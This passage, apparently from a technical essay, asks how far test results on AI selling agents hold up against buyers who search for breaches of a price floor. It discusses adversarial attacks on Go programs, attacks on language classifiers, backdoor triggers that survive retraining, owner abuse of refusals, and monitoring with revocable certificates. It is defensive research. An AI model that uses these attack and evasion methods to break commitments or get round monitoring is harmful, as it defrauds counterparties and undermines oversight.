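If the tested failure rate is 0.1% and one buyer in 1,000 is informed, the failure rate in use is about 0.2%. Reducing the tested rate by a factor of 100 only lowers the rate in use to about 0.1%, because informed buyers still succeed every time. Once the tested rate is well below *h*, the share of informed buyers, lowering it further barely changes the rate in use. *h* may also grow, because buyers have reason to share a phrase that gets a discount.

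Defenders can also argue that the worst case is a poor guide when nobody can choose the situation precisely. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Some inputs make it take exponentially long, yet it is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* to explain such cases. An adversary chooses the input, small random changes are then made to it, and the algorithm only has to do well on average over those changes.

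In the more general version that Haghtalab and colleagues use, the adversary chooses a distribution instead of an input, and it can raise any situation's probability above the uniform value by at most a fixed factor. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), which uses the same setting, notes that its results extend to any known starting distribution. For a commitment, the starting distribution could be the test distribution, and the fixed factor would then be the largest ratio ρ.

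A ratio of 100 means the buyer can narrow the situations down to any 1% of them, measured by their probability in the tests, but then gets one at random from that group. In the example with a million situations, a buyer who knows the bad one can pick a group of 10,000 that includes it. The chance of getting it is then one in 10,000, which is 100 times the tested rate and the most the bound allows.

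The bound also holds when the buyer uses earlier answers to choose the next conversation. Whatever those answers were, the probability of a breach in the next conversation is still at most ρ *R_D*. The expected number of breaches in *T* conversations is therefore at most *T* ρ *R_D*, because expected values add up even when the conversations depend on one another. This assumes that the policy stays the same throughout.

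Haghtalab and colleagues prove a stronger result for problems where this simple sum isn't enough. Suppose the ratio is 100 and there are 10,000 conversations. If we drew 2,000 random situations for each conversation, the draws would include every situation the adaptive buyer brings, except with a probability of about 2 in 100,000. So this buyer can do no more than someone who picks from a large random batch each time.

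After 3,000 clean tests, the ratio determines how much of the original limit is left. The limits below are at 95% confidence.

| Who brings the situations | Largest ratio | Limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix of buyers as in the tests | 1 | 0.1% |
| A mix in which some messages have become ten times as common | 10 | 1% |
| A buyer who can narrow the situations down to any 1% | 100 | 10% |
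| A buyer who can repeat a message that had a one-in-a-million chance in the tests | 1,000,000 | 100% |

An owner who expects a ratio of 100 can restore the limit of 0.1% by running 300,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. At one cent per simulated conversation, that costs $3,000 instead of $30. The stricter goal of a 95% chance of 10,000 dealings without a breach would take about 58 million clean tests instead of 580,000, which would cost about $580,000. These costs are high for a small shop, but the owner can calculate them in advance.

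If the owner knows which kinds of situation might become more common, running the extra tests only on those kinds can take much less work. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 more clean tests of the rarest kind of demand would have kept the limit at about 0.22% instead of 4%. With 300 more tests of every kind, the limit would have stayed at 0.1%, even if the share of any one kind had risen by ten percentage points.

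All of this depends on something keeping the ratio down. For the simplex method, small errors in the data plausibly blur the input, and few people gain from making a calculation slow. But an email arrives exactly as the buyer typed it. A buyer who can write freely to the selling agent can send the same 100 words every time, and under almost any test distribution those exact words had a negligible chance of coming up. Assuming a bounded ratio is therefore reasonable when a new advertising campaign brings in a different mix of customers, but not when a buyer has found a phrase that works.

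A failure rate from 3,000 simulated conversations is a reasonable forecast of how the agent will treat ordinary customers, but it puts no limit on how often a determined buyer can get a price below the floor. Such a buyer chooses the words, gains from a breach and can try again after a refusal. There would be a limit if buyers could only fill in a form with, say, 200 equally likely combinations of quantity and price. The failure rate for any one combination could then be at most 200 times the average, though the owner could simply test all 200.

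Montasser's thesis describes another way to get guarantees when an adversary chooses the inputs freely. The system receives its cases in batches and may decline to answer some of them. This suits the price floor, where the owner loses only a sale if the agent declines, but not the prepaid order, where declining to ship breaks the commitment.

The prepaid order is a mixed case. The buyer wants the goods, so they are unlikely to write anything meant to stop them from arriving. Ordinary mishaps, such as a late payment record or a faulty courier feed, don't target the policy's weak points either, so a tested failure rate is a fair guide to them if the tests included them at about the right frequency. But the buyer can rely on that rate as protection against the owner only as far as they have reason to think the owner can't decide which orders get a hold note. The ratio may be small if an independent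 payment service controls the records that the agent reads, but an owner who controls those records can make it as large as they like.

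## Who can search harder, the testers or later opponents

A low failure rate doesn't protect a selling agent from a buyer who knows a phrase that gets it to sell below its price floor. The owner can try to find such phrases first and train the agent to resist them. Whether this works depends on how hard each side searches. Testers usually have a few weeks before release, while buyers can keep searching for as long as the agent is in use.

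### Comparing two budgets

Suppose testers and opponents draw messages at random from the same source, and a share *p* of those messages would cause a breach. The probability that none of *n* messages causes a breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

If *p* is one in a million, testers who send 100,000 messages miss the breach with probability *e*^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Suppose the agent then deals with 100,000 buyers, each with software that tries 1,000 messages. Together they send 100 million messages, and the probability that all of them miss the breach is *e*^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. So there is about a 90% chance that the testers find no breach and the buyers later find one.

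Nobody knows *p* in advance, but we can work out the worst case. Let *r* be the number of messages opponents send for each message from the testers. The probability that the testers miss a given breach and the opponents find it is

*e*^(−*pn*) × (1 − *e*^(−*prn*))

This is low for common breaches, because the testers find them, and for extremely rare ones, because nobody does. It is highest when *pn* = ln(1 + *r*)/*r*, which gives these figures:

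| Opponents' messages for each message from testers | Highest chance, for any *p*, that only the opponents find a given breach |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Testers who can send ten times as many messages as all later opponents combined are therefore in a good position, even if they don't know how rare the breaches are. But the model favors testers in several ways.

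### What the model leaves out

An opponent needs to find only one breach, while testers have to find all of them. Suppose an agent has ten separate breaches, each with a probability of one in a million per message. Someone who sends 100,000 messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance of finding all ten with that many messages is about 6 in 100 billion.

Opponents can also share what they find. If one message in a million makes an agent break its commitment, and each message costs one cent, a random search for one that works costs $10,000 on average. That isn't worth paying to save $20 on one purchase, but someone who can use or sell the phrase 500 times breaks even. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack on the Go program KataGo that is simple enough for an amateur to copy and also works against other superhuman Go programs. Similarly, a phrase that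 fools one selling agent may fool others built on the same language model. Buyers might then find it by searching a different shop's agent, and the first shop would never see the failed attempts.

Later opponents may have better tools too. If a new method makes a breach 1,000 times as common among the messages it generates, 100,000 of its messages should contain about as many breaches as 100 million random ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives an example. The attack on KataGo required a lot of computation to train an opponent, whereas MADRID, a newer method, needs no training. It searches for situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, and it isn't limited to one type of agent. Opponents also get to see the finished product. *AutoDojo* (2026), discussing attacks on AI agents that use tools, says the attacker always moves last and adapts to whatever the defender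 has deployed.

### Defended Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well defenders can do when they know what kind of attack to expect. They studied the attack on KataGo in which the opponent captures a large ring of stones. Go seemed a favorable place to build a defense because the programs play far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the attack is clear enough that people can teach beginners to avoid it.

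Tseng and colleagues studied three defenses. The first was a set of practice games, already added by KataGo's developer, that start in the middle of the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. For the third, they trained a Go program that uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in case the weakness came from the older type that KataGo uses.

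They then trained new opponents against each defended program, with the same gray-box access the original opponent had. The number of positions a program examines before each move measures how deeply it searches. KataGo's December 2023 version plays at a superhuman level with just 64 positions per move.

| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute as a share of the defender's |
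|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defense | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Nearly all the other successful opponents used variations on the ring attack. These looked almost the same to people, and an amateur could have defended against any of them, but the programs had learned to beat only the versions they had seen. With even a little search, the nine-round defender won most of its games against nearly every earlier opponent, but it still lost to an opponent that had trained only against its final version.

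Deeper search helped the defender against some of these opponents. The one that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But the opponent from the ninth round still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536, so an owner can't count on more thinking time to fix a blind spot.

The compute shares in the table are easy to misread because most of a defender's training goes into learning Go. Tseng and colleagues measure training in GPU-days, the work one graphics processor does in a day. Of the nine-round defender's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went into the original KataGo and 6,615 into the defense itself. The opponent that won 81% of its games took 1,401 GPU-days to train, about a fifth of the amount used for the defense.

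The opponents' compute totals include the earlier opponents they started from, which a later attacker doesn't have to train again. The opponent that beat KataGo's May 2024 version has a total of 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of them went into an existing opponent. Adapting it took only 293, less than 1% of KataGo's 41,511. The transformer's opponent took more than four times the transformer's compute in total, but adapting the original attack took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

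Some of the results favor defenders. Finding the attacks for the nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to beat them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, and they recommend faster ways to find them. But the defense made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round version when both examined 4,096 positions per move. An owner who trains a selling agent hard against tricks might similarly lose some honest sales.

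Other researchers have looked for a network that resists the ring attack by design. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and trained the result on a million human games. It lowered the attack's estimated chance of success to 24%, from 70% against a network of the older type. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by the original attackers and didn't train a new opponent against their network. That omission matters because the original opponent won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, while the adapted opponent won 78% even though the transformer was searching far more deeply.

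### Why a committed policy is hard to patch

Software companies patch flaws discovered late. KataGo's developer has done the same since December 2022, and *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the result partially successful. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the follow-up work, describes the latest defenses as harder to attack but still incomplete.

The owner of a committed agent has less freedom to patch it, because counterparties rely on its policy staying the same. If the owner could quietly replace the policy to close a loophole, they could also switch to one that keeps prepayments. The owner therefore has to announce every change, and tests of the old version no longer count for the new one. The announcement also reveals that there was something to fix. Anyone who kept the old version can compare its answers with the new one's to find the loophole, then exploit it in any other shops still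 running the old version.

Keeping the policy fixed gives opponents more time. If they send 100,000 random messages a day, they find a one-in-a-million breach after about ten days on average, and they can then use it for as long as the policy stays in place. An owner who replaces the policy every month limits this, but the testers also have to start over every month.

Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while opponents are still learning how to beat it. That might work well for a Go program, but for an agent that has made a commitment, it would mean that buyers later deal with a policy nobody has tested.

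### What it costs to find the next fault

Opponents face a difficulty of their own, which is that faults become harder to find as the search goes on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this in ordinary software. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. They analyzed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 programs and found two patterns:

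- Doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find a known set of faults again.
- Finding one more new fault in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, for example doubling it for each fault.

They didn't run the larger searches. They took records from single machines and assumed that twice as many machines would go through the same inputs in half the time. Real machines lose some time coordinating, so the larger searches would take more machine time than this estimate.

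Their explanation extends the model above to many faults. If an input triggers fault *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of faults found after *n* inputs is

Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*]

Searchers are unlikely to find a breach until *n* gets close to 1/*pᵢ*, and they have almost certainly found it once *n* is several times larger than that. If an agent has one breach with a probability of 1 in 1,000, one of 1 in 10,000, one of 1 in 100,000, and so on, searchers find about one more with each tenfold increase in *n*.

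If breach probabilities are spread out evenly like this and doubling the testers' budget would find *c* more breaches, opponents with *r* times the testers' budget can expect to find *c* × log₂(1 + *r*) breaches that the testers missed. That is *c* breaches with the same budget, and only about 10*c* with 1,000 times the budget. This slow growth is reassuring to a company that can tolerate a few more bugs, but much less so to an owner who has promised that there are none.

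Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month, and that one with 100 times as many would find at most five. The 15% seems too low under their own rule. A doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so if the hundredfold increase found five bugs, a doubling should find about 0.75 on average, or about 1.2 if the attacker starts a fresh search instead of continuing the company's.

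The rule also assumes that both sides use the same tool. An opponent with a different tool may quickly find breaches that would have taken the testers' tool centuries. A slowdown in new findings also doesn't always last. When Böhme and Falk tested the program libxml2 for three months, the search began reaching new code faster partway through.

### Defense costs as models grow

Larger models might shift the balance toward defenders. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this mainly with models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Their strongest attack used the model's gradients to choose a few tokens to add to the end of an email so that the model would misclassify it. The defense was adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the successful attacks.

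The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success rates on several tasks from over 90% to below 20%. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much computing a breach takes, likewise finds that the benefit of size depends on the kind of attack.

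Attackers still gained whenever both sides doubled their computing at a given model size. For example, if attackers need 1.5 times as much computing to keep the same success rate each time the defender doubles, then ten doublings multiply the defender's computing by 1,024 and the attackers' by only about 58. The attackers' advantage shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues think attacking could eventually take more computing than defending if the trend continues.

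Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed their data with a preregistered method. Across eight model sizes, the computing needed to bring the success rate of a fixed attack on the spam models down to 10% and keep it there grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing for its defense. Because the computing used to build these models grows in proportion to their size, the computing needed for defense fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

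This is probably the best evidence that defense gets relatively cheaper with scale, but it has several limits:

- The largest of the eight models had 2.6 billion parameters, and all of them only sorted text.
- The attack had the same strength at every size, so the result doesn't cover opponents whose budgets also grow.
- The defender trained against the same family of attacks that the test used.
- The training recipe changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Canale thinks this probably made the exponent look lower than it is. For the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

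A 10% attack success rate is far too high for a commitment. If one in ten hostile messages gets a price below the floor, a buyer needs about ten attempts to get one.

The results depended heavily on which attack the defender trained against. When the defender trained against random strings of tokens, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the gradient attack. Training on the gradient attack carried over to a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients, but not to attacks that put the extra tokens at the start of the text instead of the end. The owner of a selling agent should therefore train and test with stronger attacks than buyers are likely to have, and cover every place where a buyer can write.

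### When testers can search harder

Testers do best when they have white-box access and opponents can send few messages. Suppose gradients make a breach 1,000 times as common among the testers' attempts as among random messages, so that 100,000 attempts are equivalent to 100 million random messages. If the agent deals with 1,000 buyers and accepts 20 messages from each, opponents can send 20,000 messages. Under the budget model, the chance that the testers miss a given breach and opponents then find it is below 1 in 10,000, however rare the breach is. This assumes that the testers' method can reach every breach. The results for tokens at the start of a text give reason to doubt that.

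Publishing the weights so that buyers can check the policy can remove this advantage, because hostile buyers can then run the policy privately, use its gradients and search without any limit on messages. If the owner allows only queries, it can limit how many each buyer sends, but honest buyers then get fewer tests too.

The limit on messages protects only the owner. With the prepaid order, the buyers' opponent is the owner, who holds the weights, so buyers can't restrict the owner's search and usually can't match it. Even a well-equipped tester acting for them might have to find a trigger that the owner planted.

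In a small experiment, Canale found that a triggered behavior is much easier to train out of a model when the trigger is known. He trained five language models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to give a hostile reply whenever a certain trigger appeared, and then tried to remove the behavior with further training. 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behavior if they included the trigger, but it survived in four of the five models if they didn't.

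## Which arrangements let test results carry over to later dealings

An owner who can't search for an agent's weaknesses more thoroughly than every later buyer can still change the terms on which buyers deal with it. The owner could let the agent decline unfamiliar offers, restrict what buyers can send, add random changes to each offer before the agent decides, or keep checking the agent after the tests end. Any of these can give assurance that a clean test record can't, but they all have drawbacks, and some can be abused.

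### Letting the agent decline

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, deal with opponents who repeat a successful input by letting a classifier decline some inputs after it has seen a whole batch of them. (Goldwasser worked on PAC verification with a different team.) For the selling agent, their method would work like this:

1. The owner trains a rule on *n* ordinary offers whose real value, after vouchers and refunds, the owner already knows. The rule decides whether an offer is really worth at least 100.
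2. A batch of *n* new offers arrives. Opponents may have written any of them after studying the rule.
3. The owner looks for a second rule of the same type that agrees with the trained rule on all the ordinary offers but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch.
4. The agent declines every offer on which the two rules disagree. The owner repeats steps 3 and 4 on the remaining offers until no such second rule exists.

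The correct rule agrees with the trained rule on all the ordinary offers, so if the trained rule were still wrong about more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would qualify as a second rule and the search would not have stopped. The agent also declines few honest offers, because the method never declines a training offer and the honest offers in the batch come from the same source as the training offers.

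For example, the trained rule might wrongly accept any offer with a Portuguese invoice because the training offers included none. If buyers send 10,000 such offers in a batch of 100,000, the search finds another rule that fits the training offers equally well but rejects these, so the agent declines them. If one buyer sends ten, they are too small a share of the batch for the search to detect, and the agent may accept all ten.

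Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, neither the share of errors in the batch nor the share of honest offers declined exceeds

ε = √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/δ)

where *d* is the VC dimension. If the rule is a weighted score of nine features of the offer, *d* is 10. With 100,000 training offers and a batch of 100,000, the limit is then about 6%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million of each. For some types of rule, no method can avoid needing numbers on the order of *d*/ε². A large neural network has such a high VC dimension that the formula gives no useful limit.

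Even 1% is far too high for a promise never to sell below 100, but the limit holds against opponents who know everything about the rule.

Buyers also won't wait for 100,000 other offers to come in. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time, some from an ordinary source and some from an opponent. The system doesn't know which are which, and refusing an input counts against it only if the input was ordinary. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) work out how well such a system can do in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the owner knows the distribution of ordinary offers and *d* is 10, their method makes at most about 320 mistakes in 10,000 offers and 480 in a million, however the opponent adapts. It declines at most two ordinary offers on average.

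The results are worse if the owner doesn't know the distribution, even if the opponent has to fix its inputs in advance. Reducing mistakes then means more needless refusals. Ignoring constant factors, an owner who wants equal numbers of the two should expect about 3,200 mistakes and 3,200 needless refusals in a million offers. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

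These systems also update as they learn the right answers, so the owner would be committing to a learning procedure. A buyer who tested the agent on Monday would deal with a slightly different agent on Tuesday.

An agent can decline in a negotiation by ending the conversation without a deal or passing it to a person, and either way it keeps its price floor. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) covers the case where each refusal adds a fixed loss. If a refusal adds a tenth as much loss as a mistake and opponents alter 5% of the inputs, the loss is at most that of a 0.5% error rate, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grows.

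Nothing limits how many altered offers the agent declines, so a rival could exploit its caution by sending thousands of them. The staff who review those offers would have less time for real customers.

The owner could also exploit the agent's option to decline. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a model's owner could deny service by making the model less confident about chosen cases while keeping its answers correct. With the prepaid order, the owner could keep the money and say the agent wasn't sure enough to ship. Declining protects the buyer only if it happens before payment or comes with an automatic refund.

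### Putting every offer into a fixed form

The owner could instead accept offers only on a form. Suppose it has fields for quantity (1 to 20), price (1 to 200 in whole dollars), delivery date (ten options) and voucher (five options). This allows 200,000 different offers. If the agent sees nothing else, testers can try them all for about $2,000 at one cent each. This gives them a worst-case guarantee, because a buyer can't submit an offer they haven't tried.

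This works only if the agent always gives the same answer in the same situation. The owner can ensure this by saving the 200,000 tested answers in a table and having the agent look them up. Anyone can check the table, and the owner no longer needs the network to make decisions.

The agent also has to forget earlier offers. If its answer depends on the previous offer as well as the current one, there are 40 billion cases, and testing them would cost $400 million. Buyers could still make several offers, but the agent would treat each one as the first.

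For larger forms, an owner could try to prove mathematically that no input causes a breach. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods of this kind had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes them as typically limited to smaller models. Such a proof might be feasible for a small network that reads four fields.

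The owner could use a language model to translate messages into the form, and a small network or a table to make the decision. A buyer might still trick the language model into leaving a voucher off the form, but this does no harm if the contract includes only what is on the form, because the buyer then doesn't get the voucher.

The form rules out some deals. A buyer with a good reason for a bulk discount can't explain it, and the agent can't offer a cheaper model instead. For a price floor alone, a few lines of code that check the contract are simpler and let buyers write what they like. A form is more useful for a promise to treat all buyers alike. If it has no field for the buyer's name or language, the agent can't base its decisions on them, and the owner doesn't need to test for that by rewording offers. A delivery address might still reveal a lot about the buyer.

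For the prepaid order, the form could have three yes-or-no fields: whether the payment has arrived, whether the item is in stock and whether the address is valid. There are only eight combinations, and the owner can't add a note to hold the order because there is no field for notes. The owner could still falsely report that the item is out of stock, so the buyer would need someone independent to fill in the fields.

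### Averaging over random changes to the input

With *randomized smoothing*, the owner makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them all and uses the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an opponent can move the input without changing that answer.

Suppose the selling agent checks a market report before deciding whether to hold its price, and a rival can falsify the figure in the report. The figure is $120. The owner adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $10 and finds that the agent holds its price on 97.7% of the noisy copies. Of all the agents that fit this result, the easiest to fool is one that holds its price whenever the noisy figure is above $100, two standard deviations below $120. If the rival lowers the figure by δ dollars, that agent holds its price on a share of copies equal to

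Φ(2 − δ/10)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The share stays above 50% as long as δ is less than 20. A change of less than $20 therefore can't reverse the majority decision, whatever kind of network the agent uses. In general, if a share *p* of the copies give the majority answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Cohen and colleagues show that no larger distance is possible without knowing more about the network.

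This guarantee holds against a rival because the owner chooses the noise and draws it fresh after the rival has picked the figure. The noisy copies are therefore an i.i.d. sample from exactly the distribution the guarantee covers. Random testing lacks this condition once an interested party chooses the situation.

The owner has to estimate *p* by sampling, and the distance they can be confident of grows slowly with more samples. If the agent holds its price on all of 1,000 copies, the owner can be 99.9% confident of a distance of about $25. If it does so on all of 100,000 copies, this rises only to about $38.

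On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes up to a distance of 0.5. Doubling the distance to 1.0, which lets an opponent change one pixel completely or a thousand pixels by about 3% each, reduced the guaranteed share to 37%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the full set of 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

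Smoothing also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The owner usually has to retrain the network on noisy inputs first, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that this keeps owners from directly certifying off-the-shelf models. If the vote is nearly tied, the method gives no answer, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an opponent can force this by moving an input close to the boundary between two answers.

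If smoothing takes 2,000 runs at one cent each, every decision costs $20, which would wipe out the profit on many small sales. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a check that they calibrate on a sample of ordinary inputs. Choosing the answer still takes 50 runs, but the check takes one instead of 1,950. In their main comparison, the method certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

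However, their guarantee holds only on average, over inputs like those in the calibration sample. It limits how often the check approves an answer that an opponent has changed, assuming the opponent can alter each input within the stated distance but cannot choose which inputs come up. For the selling agent, this would cover a rival who tampers with ordinary reports but not a buyer who writes the whole message.

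Randomized smoothing needs a different kind of noise for text. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks some of the words in a message and replaces them with similar ones, so distance is the number of changed words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers changes to text and small numerical changes with one certificate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that smoothing was designed for choosing among fixed answers, not for generating text. It therefore suits a decision to accept or refuse better than a counteroffer in prose.

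Random sampling can guarantee that an agent's decision stays the same when a buyer changes a few words of an offer. Suppose the agent sees only ten randomly chosen words of a 100-word offer, and the owner takes the majority decision over many such samples. If a buyer replaces four words, about 35% of the samples contain at least one of them. An agent that refused the original offer on 90% of samples must then refuse the new one on at least 55%, so the majority decision stays the same. With five replaced words, about 42% of samples are affected, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 48% and the majority decision could change. An agent that sees only a tenth of each message will also misunderstand many honest buyers.

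If a test result is certified to hold when up to four words of a message are replaced, one test of a 100-word message covers about 4 × 10^22 messages, assuming a 10,000-word vocabulary. Testers would still need at least 10^377 such tests to cover every 100-word message a buyer might write.

Smoothing also guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer. This helps when a third party alters part of a real report, because the altered version gets the same answer as the nearby original. A message that a buyer writes from scratch has no such original, and if the agent wrongly accepts it, smoothing ensures that the agent also accepts nearby messages.

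An agent usually acts many times, and an opponent can adjust to what it does. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to this case. The agent adds noise to everything it observes, and the opponent can alter those observations only by a fixed total amount over the episode. The guarantee covers the agent's total reward rather than its individual actions, because some wrong actions do little harm, such as a wrong move in the video game Pong while the ball is far away.

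Every breach of a price floor does harm, but the same theorem applies to a yes-or-no outcome for a whole episode, such as whether it contained a breach. If the smoothed agent completes 99.9% of negotiations without a breach and the opponent's budget equals one standard deviation of the noise, the breach-free rate is still at least 98.2%. With twice that budget, the rate could fall to 86%. An owner can add more noise to compensate, but *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that too much noise lowers the agent's reward.

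### Checking after the certificate

Buyers may want a tester to certify the agent before they rely on it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a preprint by a single author, proves that a test that ends can't limit what happens afterwards under these conditions:

- Everyone can see when the tester issues the certificate, and nobody can withdraw it.
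- Nobody checks the dealings that follow.
- Someone who gains from breaches can change the conditions after the certificate, and can leave them alone until then.

Before the certificate, testers see exactly what they would see from a sound agent under ordinary conditions. Any test therefore issues the certificate just as often and just as early as it would for such an agent, whatever statistic it uses. Later breaches have no effect because the decision is final. Over *H* later dealings, the expected number of extra breaches is

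*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the breach rate under ordinary conditions, *v* is the rate after someone changes them, and *c* is the probability that a sound agent gets the certificate. If these are 0.1%, 20% and 95%, then 10,000 dealings bring about 1,890 extra breaches. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also refuses certificates to more sound agents. The certificate can still be a correct statement about the period of the test.

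The result closely fits the prepaid order, because an owner can leave the orders alone during the test and start adding hold notes the next day. It doesn't depend on hidden behavior in the network, so examining the weights wouldn't help.

Singh also proves that a certificate limits the damage if the tester can revoke it. The monitoring uses a gambler, as in Li and colleagues' method, but this one bets that the breach rate is above a reference rate. The gambler's money grows with each breach and shrinks with each clean dealing, and the tester permanently revokes the certificate once the money reaches 20 times its starting amount. If the true breach rate never exceeds the reference rate, the chance that the tester ever revokes the certificate is at most 5%.

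The gambler has to spread his money over many possible breach rates. If he bets everything on one high rate, an opponent can keep the true rate a little above the reference, where he loses money on average, and the extra breaches keep accumulating. With the money spread out, the number of breaches above the reference rate is at most

√(½*H* (ln(*H*/0.05) + (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀))) + 1

where *p*₀ is the reference rate. This holds even if the opponent knows the rule and watches the gambler's balance. For 10,000 dealings and a reference rate of 1%, the limit is about 430 breaches on top of the 100 that the reference rate allows. For a million dealings it is about 4,600, so a hundred times as many dealings bring only about 11 times as many extra breaches.

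The limit is weak for rare breaches. With a reference rate of 0.1%, it is about 1,150 breaches in 10,000 dealings, although only ten would be expected at that rate. A careless opponent would cause far fewer breaches than the limit, because several in a row quickly trigger revocation.

In Singh's simulated deployments of 24 tasks, the monitor reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 on average against an opponent who knew the rule. It revoked 45 of the 48 certificates and raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. But revocation halved the number of tasks the agents carried out, so violations per task fell only from 50% to about 31%. Singh has not released the code or records, so others can't yet check these figures. The proof of the main limit is short enough for readers to check themselves.

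If an agent's commitment depends on its policy staying fixed, revocation has an advantage over repairs. The tester can leave the policy unchanged and withdraw the certificate, so buyers learn that they should no longer rely on it.

The monitor needs trustworthy reports of breaches. The owner can check the price floor by reading the price in every contract. With the prepaid order, the owner knows which goods haven't shipped but has no reason to admit it, so an independent payment service would have to collect complaints. A rival could then file false complaints to get a competitor's certificate revoked.

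The monitor also counts all breaches equally, whatever their size. An owner who held only the ten largest of 10,000 orders would stay far below a reference rate of 1%. To prevent this, a tester could set a much lower reference rate for large orders or require customers to pay for them in installments.

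## How sure a counterparty must be before relying on a commitment

Random tests, failed searches and monitored certificates all leave some chance of a breach. A counterparty can often accept that chance, but how large a chance it can accept depends on how much harm a breach would do, who would gain from one, and how easily they could try again.

### Paying in advance

Suppose a buyer can pay 40 in advance for goods worth 100 to them. The buyer gains 60 if the agent delivers and loses 40 if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability of delivery, the expected gain is

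60*q* − 40(1 − *q*) = 100*q* − 40

This is positive when *q* is above 40%, so a buyer with no better offer should pay even if the chance of delivery is 41%.

A few tests can establish this. An agent that delivered at most 40% of the time would pass four independent tests with a probability of at most 0.4^4, or 2.6%. Four clean tests therefore support a delivery rate above 40% at 95% confidence. If the buyer gains *G* from delivery and loses *L* without it, the required probability is *L*/(*L* + *G*), which rises quickly when the deal is less generous or a failure does more damage:

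| Price paid in advance for goods worth 100 | Further loss if they don't arrive | Delivery probability needed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 4 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 29 |
| 40 | 500 | 90% | 29 |
| 99 | 0 | 99% | 299 |

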